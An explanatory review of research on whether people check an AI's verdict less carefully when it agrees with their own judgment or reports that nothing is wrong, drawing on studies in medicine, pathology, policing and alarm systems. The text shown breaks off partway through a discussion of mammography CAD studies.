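# Do people check an AI's verdict less when it confirms what they expected?

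## What counts as a confirming verdict, and how scrutiny is measured

In human review of AI verdicts, a program gives an answer on a case and a person decides whether that answer stands. For example, a radiologist looks over a chest scan and expects it to be normal, then sees that an AI program reports the same images as "normal". She can recheck the parts of the lung where small tumours are easy to miss, or she can sign the report and move on to the next patient.

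Hospitals keep a person in this position largely to catch the program's mistakes, so it matters whether she checks this verdict as thoroughly as she would have checked one that surprised her. Her *scrutiny* is the work she does to find out whether the verdict is right, including the time she spends, the evidence she opens, and any second opinion she asks for.

### Expected, reassuring or wanted

The radiologist's case is hard to learn from because it mixes several things that could each make her careless. The verdict matches the judgment she already held, which makes it a *confirming verdict* (the opposite is a *contradicting verdict*). It is also an *all-clear*, an output indicating that nothing is wrong and nothing needs doing, whereas a *flag* indicates that something is wrong or needs action. And it is very probably the verdict she wants, since a normal scan is good news for the patient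 and lets her finish work sooner. In other cases, a verdict can have one of these properties without the others.

| Reviewer and verdict | Matches her judgment? | All-clear? | Wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist expects a normal scan; the AI output is "normal" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Radiologist suspects cancer and hopes to be wrong; the AI output is "normal" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Radiologist suspects cancer and hopes to be wrong; the AI marks a tumour | Yes | No | No |
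| Insurance reviewer thinks a claim is honest, but her employer rewards denials; the AI marks it as fraud | No | No | Yes |

An experiment that only pairs agreement with good news cannot show whether people check less because the verdict matches their own view or because the software found nothing. These explanations differ for a radiologist who suspects cancer and gets an all-clear. The first predicts that she will look harder at the verdict, and the second that she may drop a justified suspicion.

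The idea of unequal scrutiny is older than AI review, and its best-known demonstration concerned what people want to be true. In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez told participants they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each participant put a drop of saliva on a test strip and waited, as Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* recounts. Participants examined an unwelcome result harder than a welcome one. Ziva Kunda's review *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990) had already argued that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only as far as they can construct justifications that seem reasonable. A matching verdict from a computer would seem to be a ready-made justification of this kind.

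Edwards and Smith (1996) studied the version of the idea that concerns belief, in which people accept at face value the arguments that fit what they already think and scrutinise those that don't. The claim was already widely accepted, and they wanted to specify the process behind it. They listed Ditto and Lopez among the researchers who had proposed it, which shows how easily expecting a result is confused with wanting it. Someone who feels well both hopes and expects to be healthy, so the saliva test on its own doesn't separate the effects of hope and expectation.

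### The four combinations of right and wrong

Whether a confirming verdict does harm depends on whether it is correct, which the radiologist can't know at the time. In *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, a paper on whether AI can stand in for a second doctor, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) name the errors that can follow, pairing the person's judgment with the AI's.

| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
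|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | Both correct; an error only if the reviewer abandons a good answer | *True conflict*: an error if the reviewer overrides the AI |
| **AI wrong** | *False conflict*: an error if the reviewer gives way | *False confirmation*: the shared error stands unless the reviewer looks again |

The grid adapts one by Jussupow and colleagues (2021), who used the plainer labels "confirmation I and II" and "disconfirmation I and II". According to Rosenbacke's *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), they regarded the case where both are wrong as the worst, because the decision maker doesn't detect the problem. In a conflict, the radiologist can tell from the disagreement that somebody has made a mistake, but in a false confirmation she gets no such signal and has to look for a problem that neither she nor the program has detected.

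The use of these labels has shifted slightly. In the 2024 article, they describe the situation. A comment that Rosenbacke and two of the co-authors published in *Nature Communications* uses the conflict labels only when the physician goes on to do the wrong thing. It is clearer to use true conflict and false conflict for the situation, whatever the reviewer then does, and to keep false confirmation for a shared error that went uncorrected.

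Rosenbacke concedes that the grid has no category for "maybe", and that in medicine the correct answer is often uncertain. The grid also works best for yes-or-no questions. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people sort fictitious patients into common cold, influenza and dengue. If the patient has dengue, the participant picks influenza and the AI output is "common cold", both are wrong, but the AI hasn't confirmed the participant's answer. A false confirmation requires both to give the same wrong answer.

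### Automation bias and confirmation bias

When a person and an AI make the same error and the person doesn't catch it, there are two competing explanations. *Automation bias* means following an automated output instead of checking for oneself, whether or not the output matches what one expected. *Confirmation bias* means seeking, trusting or weighing evidence more when it fits what one already believes. (Some psychologists use the term only for one-sided gathering of evidence, while others extend it to interpretation and memory.) Research on AI advice sometimes mentions the two together. For example, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes people who take a subservient role towards AI as prone to "confirmation bias or automation complacency".

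The choice of label doesn't change the prediction for a false confirmation, where the reviewer and the software make the same mistake. A reviewer who follows the software regardless will leave the mistake uncorrected, and so will one who is pleased to find support for her own view. Outcomes alone therefore can't distinguish the two tendencies, however many such cases are examined.

Contradicting verdicts can distinguish automation bias from confirmation bias. Under automation bias, the radiologist accepts the program's answer when it contradicts hers, so she ends up right if the program is right and wrong if it is wrong. Under confirmation bias, she keeps her own answer, and the results reverse. The amount of checking should differ too. Automation bias should lead her to check every verdict lightly, while confirmation bias should lead her to check confirming verdicts lightly and contradicting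 ones thoroughly. But one person can do both, accepting the program's answer on scans she finds hard and keeping her own where she feels sure. An average over all her cases might then match neither pattern.

### Stand-ins for scrutiny

Researchers can't observe scrutiny directly, so they measure things that should accompany it. *What's the Difference?* (2026), an experiment on self-diagnosis with spoken AI advice, measures whether people changed their decision, how much their confidence shifted, and how long they took to decide.

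**Change of decision** gives the most striking figures and is the easiest measure to misread. Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2% when it confirmed them. The 1.2% does not by itself show that people had stopped checking. A contradicting verdict gives the participant an alternative to adopt. After a confirming verdict, she has much less reason to change her diagnosis and would have to come up with the alternative herself.

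Some invented numbers show how far this goes. Suppose a radiologist and a program are each right on 80 of 100 scans, the only answers are "normal" and "abnormal", and their mistakes fall independently. On average both will be right on 64 scans and both wrong on 4. They will disagree on the other 32, and she will be right on half of those. Now let her check every scan again, perfectly. She changes 16 of her 32 contradicted answers, or 50%, and 4 of her 68 confirmed answers, or about 6%. The gap is enormous and her scrutiny was flawless throughout. Had she never glanced again at a confirmed scan, the 6% would have been zero. On confirmed cases, in other words, the whole distance between perfect checking and no checking comes to 6 percentage points. (With *correlated errors*, where human and AI tend to fail on the same scans, there would be more than 4 shared mistakes to find, and somewhat more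 room for the figure to move.)

*What's the Difference?* presents these results under the heading of general confirmation bias, yet participants dropped their own diagnosis in 45.7% of the trials where the AI contradicted it, so they weren't holding to it very firmly. The change rates alone don't show whether this was automation bias or sensible updating by lay people who knew they were guessing.

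**Shift in confidence** is hard to interpret when participants switch diagnoses, because their ratings before and after then refer to different diagnoses. The researchers therefore repeated their analysis on the 76.5% of trials in which participants kept their first pick. The shift was still 1.08 points more favourable after confirmation than after contradiction, on a scale from 1 to 7. That is a sizeable effect on belief. Agreement from a competent second reader is evidence, so it should make a careful reviewer somewhat surer. Her higher confidence may well lead her to check less, but it doesn't measure how much she checked.

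**Decision time** is a more direct measure of scrutiny. Participants took an average of 2.7 seconds to finish after a confirming verdict and 6.0 seconds after a contradicting one. But contradicted participants also had to choose between two answers, which may account for the extra 3.3 seconds. To show that confirmation shortens checking, a study would need to measure how long the same people spend on a second look when they see no verdict. Time is also a crude measure of attention, since a person can stare at a screen without testing anything.

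**Evidence opened** shows more about how people spent the time. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes between participants' use of the AI's advice, the explanation supplied with it, and the underlying evidence. Participants who reported more willingness to depend on the system used its explanations slightly more often (a correlation of .26, accounting for about 7% of the variation). Those who used the evidence more tended to report less willingness to depend on the system. These are correlations, so sceptical people may be more likely to open the evidence, or opening it may make people more sceptical. Either way, it would be a mistake to combine use of explanations and evidence into a single engagement score. A radiologist who reads the program's rationale is still relying on the program's account of the scan, whereas last year's images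 give her a way to check that account independently. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because some participants treated logical fallacies in the explanations as a cue to how reliable the advice was.

Researchers can also gauge effort by having people think aloud, as Rosenbacke did with physicians who were reconsidering diagnoses. This can reveal whether someone weighed an alternative even when their answer stayed the same. The method depends on people being able to put their reasoning into words, and a researcher in the room may make them more diligent than usual.

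### Errors caught, and the cases that reliance measures skip

The remaining measure, **errors caught**, is the one a hospital would care about most. For confirming verdicts, it is how often the reviewer corrects a wrong answer that both the reviewer and the AI started with. Many experiments on AI advice collect the data needed to calculate this. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had participants make a decision before seeing the AI's, so the researchers know which verdicts were confirming. However, the usual measures of reliance leave out the confirming cases.

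The most common pair comes from Schemmer and colleagues (2023), and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out the formulas. In words:

- *Relative AI reliance* is the number of cases in which the person started wrong, the AI was right and the person ended right, divided by all cases in which the person started wrong and the AI was right.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the number of cases in which the person started right, the AI was wrong and the person ended right, divided by all cases in which the person started right and the AI was wrong.

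The two scores therefore give the share of true conflicts and the share of false conflicts that ended in a correct decision. Neither score includes cases where the person and the AI both began wrong. In the example of the 100 scans, the scores are calculated from 32 scans, and they are the same whether the radiologist catches all 4 shared mistakes or none.

This is defensible because, as von Felten and colleagues point out, when a person's first decision matches the advice, one can't tell whether they relied on the AI or stuck to their own judgment. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) restricts its measure of appropriate reliance to initial disagreement for the same reason. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also calculates acceptance of advice only where the person's first decision differed from the AI's. For data without a recorded first decision, it compares people who got advice with a control group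 who didn't. Where the control group unanimously agreed with the AI, it sets the acceptance rate to zero because the advice had nothing to change. That is reasonable for measuring persuasion but would be badly misleading for measuring checking, since a shared error could most easily go unexamined when everyone already agrees with the AI.

Other scoring schemes do include cases where the person already agreed with the AI. An older approach, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, counts any wrong final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person would have given that answer without the advice. A newer one, the dominance view, applies the label "detrimental reliance" when the person and the AI make the same error and the person keeps it, and a separate label when the person corrects it. This is much closer to what a study of false confirmation needs,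 but only 2 of the 22 experiments used it.

Even a count of uncorrected shared errors needs a comparison group. A radiologist who missed a tumour once may miss it again because it is hard to see, whether or not the AI also called the scan normal. The fair comparison is with colleagues who made the same first mistake and then looked again without an AI verdict. If they correct more of their errors than she does, the matching verdict made her less likely to correct hers. If they also spend longer or open more of the patient's file, reduced scrutiny is the likely reason.

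## When the AI agrees with the reviewer's own judgment

In the usual experiment on confirming verdicts, people judge a case alone, see the AI's answer, and then judge again. In versions of this experiment, lay people, dermatologists and other physicians seldom changed an answer that the AI had confirmed. It is much less clear whether they checked that answer less.

### Lay people and a symptom checker

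In *What's the Difference?*, from November 2026, 81 participants worked through eight cases each, or 648 trials in all. They read a short description of someone's symptoms, picked one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Then they heard a recorded voice recommend a diagnosis and relate it to the symptoms in two or three sentences. The voice was reading from a script, which matched the participant's choice in four of the cases and contradicted it in the other four. (The researchers mainly wanted to know whether a human-like voice would sway people differently from a machine-like one. They found no sign that it did.)

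Participants changed their diagnosis in 148 of the 324 trials where the AI contradicted it (45.7%) and in 4 of the 324 where the AI confirmed it (1.2%). Most participants (79%) switched at least once after a contradiction, while only 4.9% did so after a confirmation. The difference in switching is, by itself, weak evidence about how much they checked the AI's verdict.

The experiment also can't show whether anyone did better or worse by listening to the voice, because the researchers didn't score any answer as correct. They aren't doctors, and they wrote the cases from an artificially generated dataset of diseases and symptoms. They checked with peers only that the text was understandable and every option sounded plausible. Participants kept 320 diagnoses after hearing them confirmed, and nobody can say how many of those confirmations were false.

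Participants' confidence rose from 4.46 to 5.42 after a confirming verdict, a gain of 0.96 points. After a contradicting one, it fell only from 4.42 to 4.34, a loss of 0.09 before rounding. The average loss is small because it combines two sets of trials in which confidence moved in opposite directions. In the 176 trials where participants kept their diagnosis, their confidence fell by 0.36 points. In the 148 trials where they switched, they rated the new diagnosis 0.24 points higher than they had rated the old one.

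Neither figure measures how much a contradiction weakened people's belief in their first answer. Those who switched presumably lost the most faith in it, but they never rated it again. The loss of 0.36 comes only from people who kept their answer, whom the voice had failed to persuade, so it probably understates the effect of being contradicted. Comparing it with the gain of 0.96 is misleading because the two describe different sorts of people.

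Participants also answered faster after a confirmation. The researchers' statistical model puts the average decision at 2.6 seconds after a confirmation and 4.7 seconds after a contradiction. (The raw average after a contradiction was higher, at 6.0 seconds, because a few people took very long, in one case 172 seconds, probably after looking away from the screen.) But timing started only once the recording had ended and the participant had moved on, so someone who spent the recording doubting the voice's reasons and then clicked quickly would count as fast. Participants also had very little to check. In the second round they just made the choice and rated their confidence again, with no test results or reference book to consult. The experiment therefore shows fewer changes, higher confidence and quicker answers after agreement, but it can't show that people checked less.

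### Dermatologists, and images with a known answer

Melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, can look very similar to a harmless mole. A biopsy shows which it is, so experiments that use images of biopsied lesions can separate cases where the AI and the reviewer were both right from cases where they were both wrong.

Maron, Utikal and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy*, gave each of 12 dermatologists a separate set of 100 images, half of them melanomas. The dermatologists called each image benign or malignant, then later judged it again with their earlier answer shown next to the AI's answer and confidence. Their accuracy was 65.0% without the AI and 73.6% with it, while the AI's own accuracy was 81.9%.

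A larger set of results comes from an experiment in which 109 physicians judged melanomas and moles, first unaided and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI that explained its diagnoses. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, published the counts for all 1,508 pairs of decisions. The right-hand column shows percentages calculated from those counts.

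| First answers | Changed, Maron and colleagues | Changed, Wies and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0% | 58 of 853 (6.8%) |
| Both wrong | 1% | 19 of 150 (12.7%) |
| Physician wrong, AI right | 46% | 199 of 359 (55.4%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong | 39% | 64 of 146 (43.8%) |

Whether the AI disagreed with physicians affected their revisions far more than whether it was right. In the larger dataset, physicians changed 52% of the answers that the AI contradicted and 8% of those it confirmed. When the AI contradicted them, they were only about 12 percentage points more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, and in the smaller study the difference was 7 points.

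In his bachelor thesis in economics, *Why Better Information Does Not Ensure Better Decisions* (2026), Victor Rosenbacke reaches the same conclusion from 4,905 decisions by dermatologists. He compares decisions made unaided, with AI advice, and with explained AI advice, the same three conditions as the experiment with 109 physicians. The two datasets may well overlap, so it would be unwise to count the thesis as separate confirmation.

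"Conflict, not correctness" is slightly too strong as a summary, because the 109 physicians changed shared errors almost twice as often as shared correct answers. They might sometimes have noticed a mistake that matched the AI's answer. But a physician who has forgotten her first answer after two weeks may also give a different one because the image is hard, and her first answer is more likely to have been wrong on a hard image. When Maron and colleagues showed dermatologists their earlier answers again, the dermatologists changed about 1% of the shared errors.

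The AI's displayed confidence makes that 1% more worrying. It averaged 74.5% when both the AI and the dermatologist were right and 35.8% when both were wrong, so the dermatologists had a rough cue for which confirmations to rely on and which to check again. They responded to it a little. Their own confidence rose by about 12 points when both were right, but it also rose by about 7 points when both were wrong, and they let almost every shared error stand. However, even when the AI's confidence was low, its verdict still supported the answer they had already given. Low confidence is a reason to examine the image again, but it doesn't by itself justify the opposite diagnosis.

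Skill didn't obviously help either. The 15 best physicians in the larger experiment changed 1 of the 13 errors they shared with the AI, and the 20 weakest changed 4 of 41. These numbers are far too small for a firm comparison. With the AI, the best physicians' total errors rose from 26 to 38 in 205 decisions, because they changed 20 correct answers to wrong ones and corrected only 8 errors.

Unlike the symptom-checker experiment, these studies show that real errors shared by physicians and the AI persisted after a second look. But they measured only answers, and neither publication reports how long physicians spent on each image when the AI agreed with them and when it disagreed.

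### Pathologists and the weight of a nearby number

An AI's partial influence on a judgment is easier to see when people give a number than when they answer yes or no. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Pathologists do this routinely, usually by eye, because molecular tests need a minimum share of tumour cells to work properly. The experts judged 20 images unaided, then judged the same images two weeks later with a real AI model's estimate beside them. The gap was meant to keep them from remembering the images. The model was very accurate on about half the images and made large mistakes on the rest.

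The researchers focused on cases where the expert's first estimate, the AI's figure and the expert's final estimate were all too high or all too low, and the final estimate was off by more than five percentage points. In these cases, experts' final estimates tended to be closer to the AI's figure when their first estimates were already close to it. Each extra 10 points between the first estimate and the AI's figure went with about 6 extra points between the AI's figure and the final estimate (a slope of 0.61).

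Even a reviewer with no preference for agreement would end up further from the AI's figure when it was further from her own first estimate. Suppose a pathologist always moves 40% of the way towards the AI. If her first estimate is 40 and the AI's figure is 50, she moves to 44 and remains 6 points away. If the AI's figure is 60, she moves to 48 and remains 12 points away, which is twice as far even though she treated both figures alike.

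Rosbach and colleagues saw this problem and, in a further analysis, estimated how heavily experts weighted the AI's figure and their own in the final answer. When the AI's figure was within 15 points of the expert's and shared the error, it had a weight of 0.60 and the expert's had 0.25. When it was further away, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. On its face, this looks like confirmation bias, with people giving more credit to a source that already agrees with them.

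The evidence is weaker than the researchers' confident conclusion suggests. The nearby group had only 78 cases, and the standard error on its AI weight was 0.17, as large as the difference between 0.60 and 0.43. When two figures are close together, it is also hard to tell which one the expert was following. A simpler measure, the share of the distance that experts moved towards the AI, was 55% for nearby figures and 49% for distant ones. Experts were more confident when the AI's figure was nearby (3.87 against 3.24 on a five-point scale), but the images on which experts and AI agree may be easier, and this comparison doesn't subtract how confident the experts had been on their own.

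The researchers kept only cases where the final estimate was wrong, which excluded experts who began with a shared error and corrected it. Their analysis therefore can't measure how often a confirming figure stops people from correcting themselves. The slope was also 0.52 among final estimates that were nearly correct, so the pattern isn't limited to errors.

For half the images, a ten-second countdown ran at the top of the page, and the image blurred when most of the time had gone. Rosbach and colleagues expected this to make confirmation bias worse, but the slope fell from 0.65 without the countdown to 0.56 with it. The experts also moved further towards the AI's figure, covering 55% of the distance on average instead of 49%. The researchers suggest that hurried experts accepted the AI's figure whether or not it fitted their own view, so that automation bias displaced confirmation bias.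 That is plausible, but the two results are nearly the same result, because the slope measures the gap that remains after experts move towards the AI's figure, and moving further towards every figure shrinks that gap. Time pressure also made the experts rely more on the AI, so the lower slope doesn't mean they were better protected against errors they shared with it.

The pathology experiment offers tentative evidence that experts trust an AI's figure more when it is close to their own, but it did not measure checking. An expert could have carefully recounted the cells in every case and still produced the same numbers.

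### Psychologists and police officers

In two further experiments, reported in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) gave mental health professionals and psychology students written descriptions of patients and recommendations from a mock AI system. Participants made a preliminary diagnosis before seeing each recommendation. They reported more trust in the recommendation, and were more willing to accept it, when it matched their diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that differed from their own judgment.

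The trust ratings are more informative here than whether psychologists accepted the recommendation. A psychologist who already thinks a patient is depressed might accept a recommendation that treats the patient as depressed even if she considers its source worthless, because she already agrees with it. The ratings suggest that she thinks better of a source that agrees with her, but they don't show whether she then checks it less.

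Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, studied 124 Dutch police officers, who completed 294 scenarios. In each scenario, a crime had just happened and the officer had to choose between two places to intercept the suspects. A mock AI system recommended one. In a scenario about a cash machine robbery, for example, one of the places was near the motorway. Officers had told the researchers in interviews that such robbers almost always escape by motorway in fast cars, so the researchers counted a recommendation of that place as matching the officers' professional judgment.

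Officers' trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged about 5.25 for the expected recommendations and 4.73 to 4.98 for the unexpected ones. The estimated difference was 0.38 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.62. Selten and colleagues write at one point that officers trust only the recommendations that confirm what they already thought. This overstates the result, because trust in even the unexpected recommendations averaged well above the midpoint of the scale.

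Each additional point of trust was associated with a little over 25% higher odds that an officer would follow the recommendation, although the confidence interval only just excludes no effect. Officers trusted expected recommendations 0.38 points more, which would raise the odds of following them by only about 10% if that estimate is right.

Half the recommendations came with an explanation, such as that robbery suspects often flee via the motorway. Officers noticed that the explained recommendations were more detailed but didn't trust them significantly more, and explanations didn't significantly narrow the gap between expected and unexpected recommendations. Explanations also made little difference in the melanoma experiment. Of the 359 cases in which the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right, 170 ended in an error when the AI gave only its answer and 160 when it also gave an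 explanation.

The police experiment is a less direct test than the others because the researchers never asked each officer to choose a place before the AI did. They knew what officers in general would expect, but some participants may have expected something else. The motorway may also be the better guess, in which case an officer who trusts that recommendation more could be reasoning well about robbers rather than favouring a source that agrees with her. As with the psychologists, the researchers measured trust, not how thoroughly the officers examined the map.

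### Whether deference alone explains the results

Another possible explanation for these results is that agreement has no special effect, and people simply defer to the AI because they think it knows more than they do. They would then change many of their answers when the AI contradicts them and none when it confirms them, as the experiments found. *What's the Difference?* concedes that deference could explain its change rates.

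Neither group deferred to the AI completely. When it contradicted them, the lay participants kept their own diagnosis in 54% of trials and the 109 physicians in 48%. The physicians deferred less than they should have. In their 505 conflicts with the AI, they ended up right 281 times. They would have been right 146 times if they had always kept their own diagnosis and 359 times if they had always accepted the AI's.

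Other groups come closer to complete deference. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study of general practitioners, only 10% correctly disagreed with the AI's diagnosis when it was wrong, although some of the rest may have been wrong before they saw it. Doctors who regularly used a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin, were better at resisting the AI's errors. Doctors can also defer to the AI in ways their diagnoses don't show. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists saw misleading AI estimates while reading breast images. In 19.4% of the cases they classified correctly, they still changed the plan for the patient to follow the AI.

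A more moderate version of the rival reading is much harder to dismiss. In this version, people combine the AI's opinion with their own, giving the AI's whatever weight they think it deserves, and that weight is the same whether or not the AI agrees with them. *What's the Difference?* argues that the confidence ratings rule out deference, because deference should raise confidence after agreement about as much as it lowers it after contradiction, and participants' confidence rose far more than it fell. But people who give the AI the same weight in both cases can still change their confidence by different amounts, as some invented numbers show.

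Suppose a participant gives her own diagnosis a 60% chance of being right and the other two options 20% each. She believes that the AI is right 80% of the time, that its errors fall evenly on the two wrong options, and that they are unrelated to her own errors. If the AI agrees with her, then by the rules of probability her confidence should rise to 92%. If it contradicts her, her own diagnosis should drop to 25% and the AI's should rise to 67%, so she switches. Her confidence in her final answer therefore rises by 32 points after agreement and 7 after contradiction, even though she hasn't favoured her own opinion.

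A second hypothetical participant also starts at 60% but thinks the AI is right only 40% of the time, barely better than picking one of three options at random. His confidence rises to 67% if the AI agrees and falls to 56% if it contradicts him, in which case he keeps his diagnosis. The two participants' average confidence rises by about 19 points after agreement and hardly changes after contradiction. The experiment found the same pattern, including opposite movements that nearly cancel out after contradiction. Differences in how much people trust the AI are enough to produce it, since neither participant here is biased towards confirmation.

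So the lopsided confidence ratings alone can't show confirmation bias, although the real participants may not have reasoned so neatly. The pattern also varies between studies. *What's the Difference?* cites an experiment with human partners in which people could adjust a wager on their own judgment, and there too agreement raised confidence more than disagreement lowered it. But in Maron and colleagues' study, dermatologists' confidence fell more after disagreement (17 points, from 61.7% to 44.3%) than it rose after agreement (12 points, from 67.0% to 79.1%).

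The decision times are also inconclusive. Showing that people give the AI more weight when it agrees with them would be better evidence against the moderate version. The pathology experiment tested whether they do and found a difference in that direction, but it had too few cases to confirm it.

### Physicians who thought aloud

Most of the evidence on how people check an AI's verdict, rather than on the answers they give, comes from one small study. For his doctoral thesis, Rikard Rosenbacke had 11 physicians diagnose recurrent ear infections in children using data from earlier medical studies, for a total of 330 diagnoses. They diagnosed each case unaided, then could revise their diagnosis after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation of that answer. Rosenbacke set up the AI to be wrong 40% of the time and asked the physicians to describe their reasoning throughout.

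When the AI confirmed a wrong diagnosis, almost none of the physicians revised it, with or without the explanation. These false confirmations made up two-thirds of all errors in the study. That proportion reflects the study's design as much as the physicians' behavior, because an AI that is wrong in 40% of cases creates many opportunities for shared error. In the experiment with 109 physicians, the AI was wrong on about 20% of the images, and uncorrected shared errors made up 131 of the 413 final errors, or roughly a third.

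In the interviews, which are more relevant to checking, the physicians worked hard to understand why the AI disagreed with them. When it agreed, they tended to neglect the possibility that it could be mistaken. Rosenbacke's conference paper from the same research, *Heuristics and Errors in XAI-Augmented Clinical Decision-Making* (2024), examines the mental shortcuts behind such decisions. One of the two he links most closely to errors is failing to seek further information once the AI has confirmed a wrong diagnosis.

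This is the only result among these studies that directly suggests reduced scrutiny. It is also the hardest to explain as deference, because physicians who deferred to the AI would have had no reason to puzzle over it when it contradicted them.

The study includes only 11 people and relies on one researcher's interpretation of what they said. Physicians also have more to talk about when the AI contradicts them, so some of the contrast may reflect how much they said rather than how much they checked. No comparison group reconsidered the same wrong diagnoses without AI, so the interviews can't show how much of the missing scrutiny was due to the AI's agreement.

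## When the AI reports that nothing is wrong

A reviewer who wants to verify an all-clear has to search the whole case, while a flag usually gives them something specific to check, such as a marked spot on a scan. A wrong all-clear would therefore be harder to catch than a wrong flag, even for a reviewer equally willing to check both.

Experiments have repeatedly found that people overlook more problems when software wrongly reports that there are none. It is much less settled whether a wrong all-clear misleads people more than a wrong flag, and this depends partly on how one counts. Most scans and prescriptions are in order, and reviewers know it, so an all-clear also tends to confirm what they expected. This makes it easy to confuse the effect of an all-clear with the effect of confirmation.

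### Acting on an alarm and trusting its silence

Researchers studied a version of this question with alarms long before modern AI. Joachim Meyer suggested in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) that trust in a warning system has two dimensions, and developed the idea in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). *Compliance* means acting when the alarm sounds. *Reliance* means taking no precautions while it is silent. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (2016) describes reliance as accepting the lack of an alarm as a true reflection of the world. This is narrower than "reliance on AI" in research on advice, which covers verdicts of any kind. A pilot complies by shutting down an engine when the fire warning lights up, and relies by ignoring the engine gauges because no warning is lit.

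Someone who acts on a false alarm makes an *error of commission*, and someone who fails to act because no alarm came makes an *error of omission*. An error of omission doesn't by itself show that the person never looked.

In principle, compliance (trusting an alarm) and reliance (trusting its silence) should be independent, because compliance should depend on how often alarms are right and reliance on how often silence is. In practice, people don't keep the two fully separate.

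Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students steer with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The students had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range, which it did in half the trials. Some had an automated alert that gave many false alarms, and others had one that missed many failures. The researchers told them which kind of mistake to expect. The two alerts were equally unreliable, since 40 of 72 alarms were right with the first and 40 of 72 silences were right with the second.

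Students went along with 35% of the false alarms but only 5% of the all-clears that missed a failure. The rules probably contributed to this difference. A missed failure stayed visible on the gauge for at least 18 seconds, which gave students plenty of time to notice it, but they couldn't take back a hasty key press after a false alarm.

The researchers could also use the joystick to measure scrutiny, because students who kept looking at the gauge steered worse. Those who expected misses steered worse than students with a perfect alert, even before anything had gone wrong. So did those who expected false alarms, although they could safely have ignored the gauge when the alert was silent, because in their version silence always meant that the gauge was fine. Dixon and colleagues also describe an earlier eye-tracking experiment in which frequent false alarms made people look more at the raw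 data and less at their other task. False alarms can therefore make people check all-clears *more*.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, found something similar with an explicit all-clear. They showed 60 students blurred grids of nine digits for two seconds each and asked whether the grid contained a 3, which counted as a "threat". In some blocks of trials, a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat" appeared first. The researchers measured how much each colour shifted students' answers compared with blocks without cues.

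In two of the groups, green cues were right 90% of the time. Students gave weight to them when red cues were right 95% of the time and ignored them when red cues were right only 75% of the time. But they responded to red cues about equally whether green cues were right 75% or 95% of the time. Overall, students used the cues too little and would have done better by always answering what the cue indicated. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019), most studies of alarm systems find this kind of underuse.

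So in the laboratory, trust in an all-clear seems the more fragile of the two. But students in both experiments learned after every trial whether they had been right, and half the trials contained a problem. A radiologist who approves a wrong all-clear may not find out for years, if ever, and sees far fewer patients with cancer than without it.

Practising radiologists also seem to treat the two verdicts differently from the students. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology* (2022), radiologists took a program's false-alarm rate into account when it found a mammogram positive for cancer, but not when it gave a negative finding. This is close to correct, because a higher false-alarm rate makes a positive finding less believable but hardly changes the credibility of a negative one, which is wrong only when the program misses a cancer. Radiologists could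 therefore still accept negative findings from a program they know raises many false alarms.

### Unmarked cancers and missing alerts

The best-known evidence that a wrong all-clear harms experts' judgment comes from breast screening. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. A British trial with 50 film readers had found that it made no significant difference to their accuracy. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) reanalysed the trial's data in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. They noticed that when readers were unsure about a healthy patient, they tended to move closer to dismissing the case if they saw it with CAD. The software placed about two marks on the average case, so an unmarked mammogram may have been more informative than a marked one.

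The researchers then assembled 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. CAD had missed 20 of the cancers, leaving 9 unmarked and marking only the wrong area on the other 11. Twenty readers judged the cases with the CAD output, and 19 different readers judged them without it. The table shows how often each group was right, which means recalling patients with cancer for further tests and not recalling healthy ones.

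| Cases | Right with CAD | Right without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong area | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, unmarked | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, marked | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, unmarked | 94% | 88% |

The gap is widest for unmarked cancers, as one would expect if readers took the absence of marks as reassurance. But the 25-point gap probably overstates that effect. The researchers ran the group without CAD only after seeing surprisingly poor results with it, so they couldn't assign readers at random. The readers with CAD also recalled fewer patients in every row, including those whose cancers CAD had marked correctly, where a missing mark can't explain the 9-point gap. That gap may be chance, or the readers with CAD may have been more reluctant to recall anyone.

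Undetectable cancers don't explain the result either. After six experienced readers re-examined the films, the researchers concluded that six of the cancers were probably undetectable. With those six excluded, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with CAD and 54% without it.

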